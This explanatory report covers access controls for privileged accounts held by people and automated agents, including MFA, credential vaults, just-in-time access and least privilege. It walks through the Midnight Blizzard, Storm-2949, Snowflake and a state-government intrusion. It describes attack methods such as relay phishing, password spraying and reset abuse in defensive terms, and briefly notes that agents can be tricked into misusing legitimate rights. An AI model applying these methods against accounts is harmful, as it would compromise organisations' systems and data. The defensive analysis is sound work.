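# Access Controls for Standing Privileged Accounts Held by Automated Agents

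## How privileged accounts and the controls on them work

A privileged account is an account that can change or destroy systems, read large amounts of protected data, or grant rights to other accounts. In a company that runs on Microsoft's cloud services, the most powerful one is usually the Global Administrator account in Microsoft Entra ID, the directory that holds the company's user accounts. Its holder can create and delete users, reset their passwords, appoint other administrators and change the sign-in rules. Microsoft says Global Administrators "essentially have unrestricted access" and advises customers to appoint fewer than five. A Microsoft training course sets a minimum of two, so that one can reset the other's password.

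Lesser administrator roles have limited powers. According to Microsoft's table of password reset permissions, a Password Administrator can reset passwords for ordinary users, other Password Administrators and a few minor roles, but not for a Global Administrator. This restriction makes sense because anyone who can reset a password can then log in as its owner, so the right to reset a Global Administrator's password gives about as much power as the role itself.

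Traditionally, an organisation assigns such a role once and leaves it in place. The user becomes what Microsoft calls a "permanent admin", whose rights stay active between tasks. This is known as standing privilege. An intruder who takes over the account gets all of these rights at once and is hard to spot. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1078 Valid Accounts*, an entry from a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, intruders with working credentials may avoid malware to escape detection. Some of these accounts no longer have an active owner, and the Center points out that nobody is then around to notice odd behaviour.

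Organisations mostly rely on three controls for privileged accounts. Multi-factor authentication protects against stolen passwords, credential vaults protect against copied secrets, and just-in-time access grants rights only when they are needed, so that they don't sit idle. Engineers designed all three for human administrators. Many privileged accounts now belong to programs, including some in which a language model decides what to do next, so it matters which assumptions about the user are built into each control.

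### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of a person, or other agent outside the protection system, who makes a request. It defines authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds access rights and is accountable for their use, and it need not correspond to a single person. Someone in charge of valuable data may want a second principal, without access to that data, for everyday work. Several people may also share a principal, which makes it harder to determine later who did what.

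Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard. The guard can check a list of names, which requires him to identify each person at the door. Or he can accept tickets, in which case he checks only that the ticket is the right one, not how the bearer got it. They observed that most real systems combine the two. One guard checks the list and hands out temporary tickets, which the other guards accept.

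In a modern login, the user presents a credential (a password, key or certificate) and receives a token, a string that the system accepts with each later request as proof of identity or permission. In the simplest designs, anyone who copies the token can do what its owner can until it expires.

A human account belongs to a person, while a machine account belongs to a program, such as the nightly job that copies a database to backup storage. An AI agent, meaning a system in which a language model chooses its own actions and carries them out with tools and credentials, usually runs on a machine account or uses the account of whoever started it. The directory treats all these accounts much alike. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators assign the same roles to users, groups, service principals (the identities of applications) and managed identities. A managed identity is a form of workload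 identity, in which the platform confirms the program's identity from where and how it runs, so nobody has to store a password for it.

An automated agent is less predictable than a scheduled backup job. The backup job takes the same steps every night, so its owner can list the rights it needs. An agent's next step depends on what it has just read, which makes that list much harder to write. A valid login also doesn't make a request sensible. If an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate rights on his behalf, the request still comes from the right identity and is for a permitted action. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

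### Least privilege

The rule for how many rights an account should have dates from the 1970s. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer published five design principles in 1974, drawn from his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. He and Schroeder expanded the article the following year to include eight principles. One of them is least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

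Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents. A program with fewer rights can do less damage when something goes wrong. When fewer privileged programs interact, unintended uses of a privilege are less likely, and auditors have fewer programs to check after a misuse. These benefits don't depend on there being an attacker, so the rule also applies to holders who mean well. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their design principles as absolute, but they saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

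An organisation can limit privilege in scope or in time. Scope means the operations a credential permits and the resources it can reach. Microsoft advises giving someone who mostly manages users the User Administrator role instead of the Global Administrator role, because a narrower role limits what an attacker can do with a stolen account. Scope tends to grow again as people change teams and keep their old access, so Microsoft recommends regular reviews to find and remove access they no longer need. Just-in-time access, described below, limits privilege in time.

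### Multi-factor authentication

A password is the same string every time, so anyone who has seen it once can use it. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two kinds of proof, typically something the user knows and something the user has, so a stolen password alone is not enough. How much protection this adds depends heavily on the second proof.

A one-time code from a phone app depends on a secret key that the app and the login server both store during set-up. At each login, both combine the key with the current time and shorten the result, usually to six digits. The user types in the app's code, and the server compares it with its own. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the time value to change at least every two minutes. The server may accept each code only once and must disable the authenticator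 after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. With a million possible six-digit codes, someone making 100 guesses has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of success.

Guessing is not how attackers beat these codes, however. They use a relay site:

1. The attacker puts up a copy of the login page at a similar-looking address and lures the administrator there.
2. The administrator types in a user name, a password and the current code.
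3. The attacker's server forwards all three to the genuine site within seconds, while the code is still good.
4. The genuine site finds a correct password and a fresh code, and logs the attacker in.

The single-use rule doesn't help, because the attacker uses the code first. NIST attributes the flaw to manual entry, because a code that a person copies by hand isn't tied to the session in which the server receives it. The trick is much older than the web. Saltzer and Schroeder described a computer that "masquerades" as the one the caller wanted, collects the password and ends the call with an unsurprising error message.

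A hardware security key closes this route. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for such keys, the device uses a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each site where its owner registers. The private key stays in the device, and the site stores only the public key. At login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the device along with the domain name of the site the browser is actually connected to. The device finds the private key for that domain, waits for the user to touch the device, and signs the challenge. The site then checks the signature with the public key.

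If the same attacker relays traffic between the administrator and the genuine site, he can fetch a real challenge and pass it along. But the administrator's browser is connected to the attacker's domain, so it gives the device that domain's name. The device has no key for that name, so it produces no signature for the attacker to forward. The attack fails even if the fake page fools the administrator. This meets NIST's test for phishing resistance, which requires the protocol to protect the user without relying on the user's vigilance.

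NIST recognises a second method, channel binding, which it considers more secure. The user's device signs an identifier of the encrypted connection, as the smart cards of US federal employees do. A relay then fails even if the attacker has obtained a certificate in the genuine site's name.

A break-in at the login server would also do more harm with one-time codes than with public keys. To check one-time codes, the server has to hold a copy of every user's secret key, and a thief who steals those copies can generate valid codes, whereas stolen public keys would not let the thief pass the login check.

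Many organisations instead use a phone prompt with an "approve" button. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how this typically fails. An attacker who already has the password sends prompt after prompt until the user approves one by accident or out of annoyance. Number matching makes this harder because the user has to copy a number from the login screen into the phone. CISA (2022) recommended it only as an interim measure for organisations that could not yet move to phishing-resistant MFA. NIST has since stopped accepting prompts in which the user merely compares two values and approves. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* ranks WebAuthn and certificate-based logins highest and urges system administrators in particular to adopt them.

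Even the best MFA is a check at login. After login, the browser holds a session token, and a thief who copies it may need neither the password nor the security key. Malware on the administrator's own computer can also act inside the open session. MFA does not limit the account's rights or prevent mistakes by an authorised user. It also assumes that a person is present, since a scheduled program cannot touch a security key.

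### Credential vaults

Some secrets, such as a server's master password or a database key, are shared by several people. They tend to keep copies in notes, scripts and chat messages, and after a year or two nobody knows how many copies exist. A credential vault is a service that stores privileged credentials, releases them under a policy, logs their use and replaces them. The *Privileged Account Management* guidance from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the catalogue of attack techniques, recommends vaults for storing and rotating credentials, and monitoring and logging for accountability.

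Suppose an administrator has to repair a database server. She logs in to the vault under her own name, ideally with a hardware key, and asks for the server's administrator password. If the vault's policy allows her to have that password at that hour, the vault releases it for a fixed period or, in some products, opens the connection for her without showing her the password. The vault logs who took out which password, when, and for how long. MITRE's *User Account Management* (2019) also lists tools that record the privileged session. When she returns the password or her time runs out, the vault replaces the password on the server with a new random one.

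That last step, rotation, makes any copy of the old password useless, whether she pasted it into a script or malware read it off her screen. Saltzer and Schroeder already mentioned giving passwords an expiry date or a usage count to limit the value of a compromised one.

Having a vault replace passwords regularly is compatible with NIST's current advice, which forbids login systems from making their users change passwords periodically and requires a change only on evidence of compromise. People who must keep memorising new random strings write them down, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, and so create copies for somebody to find. A vault avoids this problem because nobody has to memorise the passwords it generates and replaces.

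The vault's log shows who had the password to a shared account at a given time. If six people share one administrator account, the server's own records show only the account's name. The log doesn't prevent misuse, however, and Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on records of a compromise instead of prevention, since a clever attacker can erase the traces. Storing the log where the administrators it covers cannot edit it would partly address this objection.

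A vault leaves several gaps. A checked-out secret works for anyone who holds it until it is rotated, which may be hours later. The vault doesn't protect secrets that were never stored in it. It also becomes a target itself. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder explained uniform protection with the example of diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. Separate policies for separate secrets reduce the problem, although whoever administers the vault may still be able to reach them all. A credential broker narrows the first gap by making the authenticated call itself, so the agent never sees the credential.

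A more basic limit is that vaulting a password does not reduce the account's rights. The database account in the example keeps its full rights all night while the vault holds its password, so an intruder who gets into the account another way can use those rights.

### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access replaces standing rights with temporary ones, which a user gets on request and loses automatically after a limited time. Microsoft's version, Privileged Identity Management, is a convenient example because the company documents the steps in detail.

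*Eligibility.* An administrator assigns the role as "eligible" rather than "active". Microsoft defines an eligible assignment as one that requires the user to take some action before using the role, while an active assignment requires none. Once the user activates the role, they have the same access as a permanent holder. The assignment also has a scope, which limits it to certain resources, and may have start and end dates. Some organisations must follow a security rule for Entra ID, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), under which any privileged role with an active assignment marked "Permanent" is a finding, the auditors' term for a failed check.

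A user who needs the role requests it by selecting it, choosing a duration and entering a reason. She can also set a later start time, according to Microsoft's instructions. The organisation sets the maximum duration, which can be from one to 24 hours according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. The organisation can also require MFA and a support ticket number with the request.

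*Approval* is optional. Microsoft says that if the organisation turns it on, the designated approvers receive an email and have 24 hours to respond. If none of them does, the user has to submit a new request. Approval applies the principle of separation of privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to the computer scientist Roger Needham. If a lock needs two keys held by different people, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Here, the two people are the requester and the approver. Naming more approvers doesn't increase the number who must agree, because Microsoft completes the approval as soon as one of them does.

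When the role becomes active, the service records the event in the audit history and can notify other administrators. When the time runs out, the role is no longer active, but the user remains eligible to activate it again.

Requiring users to activate a role before using it deals with idle rights. A thief who steals the password can do very little with the account until he activates the role. How much this hinders him depends on the activation settings, and the defaults are weaker than one might expect. Microsoft warns that users may not see an MFA prompt at activation if they already passed one earlier in the session. An organisation can require a new login at activation, but for ten minutes after each login the user can activate further roles without another. Once active, the role also works from any other session, device or location where that user is logged in. A company that requires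 a managed laptop for activation therefore needs a separate policy to prevent the role from being used on an unmanaged one. The service also does not check the ticket number entered at activation against any ticketing system, so it accepts invented numbers.

Some accounts need privileges that do not depend on activation. If every top administrator needs approval to activate their privileges and nobody has named an approver, the organisation locks itself out. Microsoft advises naming specific approvers and keeping emergency access accounts for when the normal route fails. It also warns that anyone who manages the sign-in policies can change or remove the conditions for activation, and advises protecting these people as highly privileged users.

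Requiring an account holder to give a reason and answer a prompt before activating a role suits people better than machine accounts. A program that runs every few minutes would need either someone to approve its requests around the clock or the ability to activate its own role, in which case a thief with the program's credential could activate it too. One attempted substitute is to have a system issue permissions for a single task.

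### An illustration: hours of exposure

Just-in-time access can reduce the time a privileged role is live. A permanent administrator role is live for all 8,760 hours of the year. If, in a hypothetical case, its holder instead activates the role for one hour twice a week, it is live for 104 hours, or about 1.2% of the year.

| Arrangement | Hours live per year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent role | 8,760 | 100% |
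| One hour, twice a week | 104 | 1.2% |
| Eight hours, every weekday | 2,080 | 23.7% |
| 24 hours, twice a week | 2,496 | 28.5% |

The last two rows show how quickly convenient settings shrink the gain. An administrator who activates the role every morning for the working day leaves it live for almost a quarter of the year. One who needs it only twice a week, but always picks the longest duration available and never switches it off early, leaves it live for slightly more of the year.

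An intruder with malware on the administrator's computer can wait for her to activate the role, which takes at most a few days if she does so twice a week, and then use it alongside her. The 1.2% would be his chance of finding the role active only if he arrived at a random moment, stayed only for that moment and could do nothing to activate it, and real intruders don't behave that way.

The figure also doesn't account for an attacker who can request activation himself. If the role needs no approval and the session he has taken over already satisfies MFA, he can activate the role whenever he has the session by picking a duration and typing a plausible reason. The true exposure is then much closer to the permanent case than to 104 hours. Requiring approval helps if the approver knows what the administrator is supposed to be working on and asks about requests that look odd.

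An hour is also enough time for an intruder with an active Global Administrator role to appoint a second administrator or create a new credential for an application. Both remain after the role expires, and it would take an access review or an alert about the change to reveal them.

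## Administrator accounts protected by a password alone: a US state government and Microsoft

Two intrusions that became public in early 2024, one at a US state government organisation and one at Microsoft, began with accounts that needed only a password. In both, the intruder used the first account to reach a second identity with wider rights, which the organisation had left active all the time.

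### A former employee's account

CISA's February 2024 advisory *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* covers the intrusion at the state government organisation, which CISA does not name. The organisation learned of the intrusion after someone posted documents with details of its users and computers on a dark web brokerage site.

The intruder had used a former employee's administrator account to log in to the state government's virtual private network (VPN), the gateway for remote access. Nobody had disabled the account promptly when the employee left. CISA thinks the password probably came from a separate data breach, because the login details had appeared in public collections of leaked accounts.

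The account gave access to two virtual servers. One was a copy of the former employee's workstation, and the other ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The organisation confirmed that the SharePoint server stored administrator credentials for a second account locally, and CISA thinks the intruder probably took them from there. CISA classes this as credentials in files, but does not say whether the file was a script, a settings file or somebody's notes.

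The second account was a domain administrator account that controlled the organisation's own network. It also had administrator rights in the organisation's Azure tenant (its separate area of Microsoft's cloud), which hosted sensitive systems and data. Neither account had MFA.

Within 73 seconds the intruder ran four queries against Active Directory, the directory of the organisation's internal network. The queries returned details of users and computers, the network's trust relationships with other networks, and a list of its administrators and service accounts. CISA believes that these queries produced the files later offered for sale. The intruder also logged in to file-sharing services on various machines, four of them with the former employee's account and twelve with the domain administrator account. CISA found no sign that the intruder moved into Azure, although the domain administrator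 account could have made this possible.

Intruders often collect more credentials after the first login. In a report covering July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft found this in 52.2% of intrusions that began with valid accounts, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

The table below gives the likely effect of each control on an intruder who had already reached that step.

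| Step | MFA | Removing the former employee's account | Just-in-time access | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the VPN with the leaked password | Stops it | Stops it | No effect, since logging in needs no administrator rights | Stops it only if the vault had changed the password since the leak |
| Read the second account's credentials on the SharePoint server | No effect, since the intruder is already logged in | Stops it if done in time | Stops it if only an administrator could read the file | Stops it if nobody kept a copy outside the vault |
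| Use the second account as an administrator | Stops it wherever the login asks for a second proof | No effect, since this is a different account | Stops it unless the intruder can activate the role | Stops it if the vault has since changed the password |
| Query the directory | No effect | No effect once the intruder has another account | Little or no effect | No effect |

MFA on the VPN would probably have kept this intruder out. Even six-digit codes should have been enough, because he seems to have had only an old password and no contact with its owner. MFA on the domain administrator account would have been less certain to stop him. Windows file sharing usually accepts a password without a second factor, so an organisation can require MFA for its administrators' web logins and still leave file sharing protected by a password alone.

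Just-in-time access would probably not have prevented the theft. By default, Active Directory lets any logged-in user look up most of what the intruder copied, so he could have run much the same queries from an account with no administrator rights. The benefit would have been in Azure, where the domain administrator account would have had no special rights until someone activated them. CISA recommends just-in-time access for administrators. It also recommends separate administrator accounts for the internal network and Azure, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to both.

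Whether a vault would have helped depends a lot on which password leaked. Administrators usually log in to a vault with a personal password, which the vault doesn't replace after each use. If the former employee's leaked password was of this kind, only MFA or removing the account would have made it useless. A vault would have been much more likely to protect the credentials on the SharePoint server, provided that whoever put them there had used it.

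The organisation's response covered most of these points. It disabled the former employee's account, took both servers offline, changed the domain administrator's password and removed that account's administrator rights. It also turned on MFA for all administrators and disabled the administrator accounts it didn't need. Its ability to remove the domain administrator's rights suggests that the account had not needed them at all times, though CISA does not say who took over its work.

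### Midnight Blizzard and the old test application

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In its first disclosure, on 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) said that the group had guessed its way into an old test account and then "used the account's permissions" to reach corporate email. Six days later the company gave more detail in Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). In this fuller version, the decisive permissions belonged to an application:

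1. The group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts, a technique known as password spraying. It kept the number of attempts low to avoid lockouts and sent them through residential internet addresses, so that they looked like ordinary users' traffic. One guess worked, on an account without MFA in an old test tenant.
2. From there the group found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
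3. It created more applications of its own, and a new user account with which it approved them in the corporate environment.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role called "full_access_as_app", which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.
5. The new applications logged in to Exchange Online and collected corporate email.

The group read the mail of senior leaders and of employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. Microsoft says the group was initially looking for information about itself. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January.

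The test account was in a non-production tenant, so its own rights were probably of little use to the group. It was valuable because it led to an application with rights elsewhere. *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, describes the result as a move from the test tenant into Microsoft's main production tenant.

Such a move is possible because a developer can register an application in one Entra ID tenant and an administrator of another tenant can grant it rights there. Someone who controls the registration can generally add a new secret or certificate to it and log in as the application wherever it has rights. A company that guards its corporate tenant carefully can therefore still be exposed through a forgotten test tenant. Microsoft did not explain in January exactly how the group took over the application, but adding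 a credential would be the obvious way.

The application was also more useful to the group than an ordinary employee's account would have been. A stolen employee login typically opens one mailbox, while this application could grant a role that gave access to other people's. An application also logs in as itself, with no person present to answer an MFA prompt. Microsoft points out that attackers who control such applications can keep their access even after they lose the account they started from. If Microsoft had noticed the guessed password in December and only reset it, the group could have kept reading email through the new applications, if they already existed.

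| Step | MFA | Removing unused accounts and applications | Just-in-time access | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the test account's password | Stops it | Stops it if someone removes the account | No effect | Stops it if the vault had set a long random password |
| Take over the test application | No effect on a session that is already open | Stops it if someone removes the application | Stops it only if managing the application required an inactive role | No effect if the group added its own credential |
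| Give the new applications access to mailboxes | No effect, since an application logs in | Stops it if someone removes the test application | Stops it if the application's own rights were inactive and the group couldn't activate them | No effect |
| Read the mailboxes | No effect | Stops it only if someone removes the new applications | Limits it if the role expires | No effect |

MFA would have been effective only at the start of the attack. Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require MFA. That assurance covers new tenants, but this account predated the policy. In its first disclosure, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to the old systems it owns, even where this disrupted existing business processes.

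Just-in-time access has a gap at the second step. CISA notes in its advisory on the state government case that, by default, any user in Microsoft's cloud directory can register applications and manage the ones they create. A person can therefore control an application without an administrator role, so an organisation that made all its administrator roles temporary would still leave this kind of control permanently in place. Microsoft did not say whether the test account controlled the application this way or through a role.

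At the third step, just-in-time access would have helped only if a person had to approve each activation, because otherwise the group could have activated the application's rights itself. Nobody was using the application, so deleting it would have been simpler and more effective.

Once an application has a valid role, narrowing its scope helps protect the mailboxes, while none of the four controls does much. Microsoft recommends restricting each application to the specific mailboxes it needs, and checking whether applications with full mailbox access still need it. For example, a videoconferencing service that manages the calendars of ten meeting rooms does not need to read the chief executive's mail. However, the restriction would only work if the intruder could not get around it. Limiting the test application to ten mailboxes would not have been enough, because it could apparently grant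 full mailbox access to other applications.

A vault could have made more difference afterwards. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into other systems, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the email contained secrets that Microsoft and its customers had sent each other. If they had exchanged these through a vault, the secrets would not have been in the mailboxes. Rotating the secrets frequently would also have shortened the useful life of any copies that people still emailed. The group meanwhile kept guessing passwords, and in February it made up to ten times as many guesses as in January.

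### Users who approve genuine prompts

Turning on MFA would probably have stopped both intrusions at the first login. But a user can complete a genuine MFA check on an attacker's behalf, as happened in an attack that Microsoft described in May 2026. Microsoft calls the group behind it Storm-2949, and is highly confident that it abused self-service password reset, the feature that lets people who have forgotten their password choose a new one after passing MFA. The method works like this:

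1. The attacker starts a password reset in the name of the target.
2. He contacts the target, for example posing as IT support, and says that the account needs urgent verification.
3. The target approves the MFA prompts, which really do come from Microsoft.
4. The attacker sets a new password and removes the target's phone numbers, email addresses and authenticator app from the account.
5. He registers an authenticator app on his own device, and the target can no longer log in.

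This attack has no fake login page for the user to spot. Number matching wouldn't help much either, because an attacker who is talking to the user can read out the number. Storm-2949 repeated the procedure with several people at the same organisation, including IT staff and senior leaders.

These account thefts led to a much larger breach because the stolen accounts had standing privileged roles in the organisation's Azure systems. One account was the owner of a credential vault, and in four minutes the group changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets. Microsoft believes these included the credentials for the production web application the group had been trying to reach. The group then entered the application and took its sensitive data. It also used the stolen roles to open a database server's firewall to itself and to get the keys to several storage accounts.

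The organisation had put its secrets in a vault, as CISA advises, but the vault was only as safe as the accounts that could change its settings. Just-in-time access would have left the owner role inactive when the group arrived. But the group had registered its own MFA device, so it could have passed an ordinary MFA check when activating the role. Requiring a colleague's approval would have been a better obstacle, provided the colleague checked the request through a channel other than the stolen account.

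Least privilege stopped two of the group's attempts, even though the attackers had passed every login check. The group tried to add credentials to an application's identity, which would have given it access independent of the stolen accounts, and to read the vault through a virtual machine's managed identity. In both cases, the identity it was using lacked the necessary permission.

### What phishing-resistant MFA changes

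After Storm-2949, Microsoft advises requiring phishing-resistant MFA for administrators and other privileged users. A hardware key doesn't send the user a prompt that could approve a login on someone else's computer. If the organisation accepts only phishing-resistant MFA, an attacker who resets the password and registers an ordinary authenticator app still can't log in.

An attacker may, however, be able to register his own key by exploiting the procedure for replacing lost ones, which every organisation needs. If a phone call to the help desk is enough to get a new key registered, the account is only as safe as the help desk's identity checks. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025) lists voice-based "help desk" scams among the usual ways attackers gain access. Phishing-resistant MFA therefore needs equally strict rules for resetting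 passwords and registering new devices.

Attackers can also use a stolen session to get past MFA. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), an annual report from a security company that investigates break-ins, describes a company where employees entered their passwords on a fake page and approved the MFA prompts. Nearly a week later, the attacker replayed a stolen session token and got in again without triggering a prompt. The company rarely asked for MFA and let sessions run for a long time. The attack affected more than a fifth of the employees before Sophos stopped it.

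A hardware key would have defeated the fake page, but not malware that copies a token after a proper login. To counter such malware, Sophos recommends binding each token to the device that received it, so that a copy doesn't work on another device.

### How many break-ins involve missing MFA

The closest recent figure is from the same Sophos report, in which 59.46% of incidents involved a victim that had not enabled MFA or had not fully configured it. The report covers 661 cases from 70 countries and territories that Sophos teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent figure a year earlier was about 64%.

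Sophos counted incidents rather than accounts, so the figure doesn't measure the share of compromised accounts that lacked MFA. It combines organisations that had no MFA with others that had set it up badly, including some that wrongly believed it was on. All the cases come from Sophos's own clients, and 84% of the cases involve organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, so the figure may be quite different for large companies with dedicated identity teams.

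It is also hard to estimate from this figure how much protection MFA provides, because that depends on how common incomplete MFA is among similar organisations that had no break-in. If 30% of all comparable organisations had incomplete MFA and accounted for 59% of the incidents, they would be about 3.4 times as likely to have one as the rest. If the share were 50%, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, and at 59% there would be no difference. Sophos does not report this share, and even with it the comparison would be rough, since organisations that neglect MFA probably neglect other things too.

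Microsoft's claims are much stronger. The company wrote in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That figure is a share of attempts, and Help Net Security reported from the same year's Microsoft data that more than 97% of identity-based attacks were password guessing. A control that stopped only guessed passwords would therefore block more than 97% of attacks. The small remainder includes attacks in which someone relays a code, talks a user through a reset or steals a session, and a determined intruder will turn to these methods.

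Attackers seem to be moving from stolen passwords to sessions that are already logged in. According to Infostart's *Erős jelszó?* (2026), a Hungarian news report on Microsoft's 2026 data, password attacks fell by 26% in a year, which Microsoft took as evidence that MFA works. In 44.6% of cases, the attacker got around MFA by taking over a logged-in session. Infostart does not say which cases this percentage refers to, so it can't be compared with the Sophos figure, and the fall in password attacks could have other causes. Still, both numbers fit the view that MFA has made stolen passwords less useful and logged-in sessions more attractive.

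This evidence is mainly about people logging in, but the gaps in MFA coverage that Microsoft found in 2025 were particularly common among service accounts and other non-human identities.

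## Separate rules for people and programs: Snowflake after the 2024 thefts

Snowflake is a US company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. In 2024 thieves took data from many of its customers by logging in with old passwords. Snowflake then decided to end password-only logins for both people and programs, so programs needed another way to log in.

### The thefts

The thefts began in April 2024. The *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) from Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated them, attributes them to a group the firm calls UNC5537. The group downloaded Snowflake customers' data, tried to extort the customers and offered the data for sale. Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems.

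Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords, browser cookies and similar data. The infected machines were work or personal computers of customers' employees and contractors. In several cases, the malware first infected a computer that a contractor also used for gaming and pirated software. Contractors often work for several companies, so one infection can expose more than one customer.

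The oldest password came from an infection in November 2020, almost three and a half years before the thefts, and it still worked. At least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had credentials that were exposed earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026). Customers might have found many of them before the thefts by searching collections of stolen passwords.

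According to Cybersecurity Dive, Mandiant found that the affected accounts had no MFA and that their stolen passwords were still valid. Mandiant also found that the customers had not set a network policy, which limits the addresses from which Snowflake accepts a login.

An account that can query a company's whole customer database is privileged even if it has no administrator rights. AT&T, for example, lost six months of call and text records from 2022 for nearly all its mobile customers. An employee might use such an account every working day, so just-in-time access would have helped less than it does with rarely used administrator roles.

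MFA would probably have stopped most of these logins. Mandiant recommends hardware keys or authenticator apps and describes both as resistant to relay sites, which overstates the protection from apps whose codes the user types in. Typed codes should still have been enough here, as in the state government case. Yearly password changes would have made the oldest passwords useless, but not one stolen the week before it was used. A network policy would have forced the thieves to connect from an address the customer trusted.

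The number of customers that lost data is less clear. Duo reported that Mandiant said in June 2024 that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 "potentially exposed" organisations. Two years later, when the Canadian hacker Connor Moucka pleaded guilty, the Justice Department's press release *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* put the number of compromised organisations at over 165, but it also quoted an official who said over 150. The count of notified organisations seems to have been reported later as a count of victims.

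Snowflake (2024) said that the campaign targeted users with single-factor authentication and reported finding no flaw or misconfiguration in its platform. It found that a thief had entered a former employee's demo account, which also lacked MFA but held no sensitive data. The customers had left MFA off, which Snowflake allowed. In July 2024, about three months after the thefts began, the company announced a policy setting that let administrators require MFA for every user in an account.

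### Why MFA does not transfer to programs

Suppose a retailer has a program that logs in to its Snowflake database at two in the morning with a user name and password, adds up the previous day's sales and updates a report. If the retailer turns on MFA for every account, logging in also requires a code. Nobody is there to type it, so the managers find the figures missing when they arrive. Keboola, whose software moves data in and out of Snowflake, describes this problem for unattended database connections and reporting tools in its notice *Action Required* (2026).

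An engineer could get around this by copying the secret key used to generate the codes, usually called the seed, into the program's settings file next to the password, so that the program can produce the codes itself. But anyone who copies the file gets both secrets and can compute valid codes for as long as the seed is in use.

Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 5% chance of copying the settings file, which holds the password, and a 2% chance of getting the seed from an employee's phone. If these events are independent, the thief has a 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, chance of getting both. If the seed is also in the settings file, the chance is 5%, the same as with a password alone, because copying the file yields both values the server checks.

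A stored seed helps against someone who guesses the password or finds it in an old leak that didn't include the seed. A long random key used only for this program would do the same with less effort. Moving the seed to another server helps if the thief has only an old backup of the settings file. But the program must fetch the seed without a person's help, so an intruder who controls the program's machine can usually fetch it too.

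Attackers also target the server's copies of the seeds. The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026) describes a 2025 theft by suspected North Korean hackers. They found a database credential in a program's environment variables, the settings passed to it at startup. They used it to get into the production database, where they reset passwords and changed the MFA seeds of several high-value accounts.

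### Snowflake's user types and timetable

Snowflake responded by labeling each user as a person or a program and applying different login rules to each group. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* defines three user types.

| Type | Intended for | Login with a password |
|---|---|---|
| PERSON | People | Only with a second factor, once the new rules apply |
| SERVICE | Programs | Never |
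| LEGACY_SERVICE | Programs that have not yet moved to another method | Allowed without a second factor until the final phase |

A user without a label counts as a person. This is a sensible default, because if an administrator forgets to label a program, the program stops working and somebody notices. If unlabelled users counted as programs, a forgotten label could leave a person without MFA for years.

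In September 2024, Snowflake (2024) announced that people in new customer accounts would need MFA by default from October, but service users would not. It recommended that programs authenticate with external OAuth, in which the customer's identity system issues a token, or otherwise with a key pair.

Customers with existing accounts got much more time. Snowflake first promised to block password-only logins by November 2025. It later moved the final date to August 2026 and then, after customers complained that the intermediate steps were too complex, to October 2026. The revised timetable has three phases:

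1. From September 2025 to January 2026, people who log in with a password to Snowsight, Snowflake's web interface, have to start using MFA.
2. From May to July 2026, the requirement extends to every newly created human user, whatever tool they use. Administrators can no longer create LEGACY_SERVICE users or give an existing user that label.
3. From August to October 2026, it extends to all remaining human users. Snowflake converts all LEGACY_SERVICE users to SERVICE, and their passwords stop working.

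The Snowsight phase gave little protection against a repeat of the 2024 thefts. A thief with an existing user's password could still connect from a reporting tool, with no further check. According to TechTarget, UNC5537 had a custom attack tool, so it wasn't limited to Snowsight, the web interface.

In early October 2026 the last phase is still under way, and each customer account has its own date. For the accounts it runs, Keboola scheduled the change between 7 and 14 September, after the summer holidays, so that customers would be at work if something broke. Trial accounts remain exempt, as do reader accounts, which a customer can set up to share data with outsiders.

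Keboola's notice also helps explain why the change took so long. It warns that a production process may depend on a password that no person uses to log in, and that Keboola can't see every such dependency from outside. A company that switched off its old passwords would learn which programs needed them only when those programs failed. To help customers find such accounts earlier, Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) introduced a tool that identifies inactive accounts, LEGACY_SERVICE users and people who log in with only a password.

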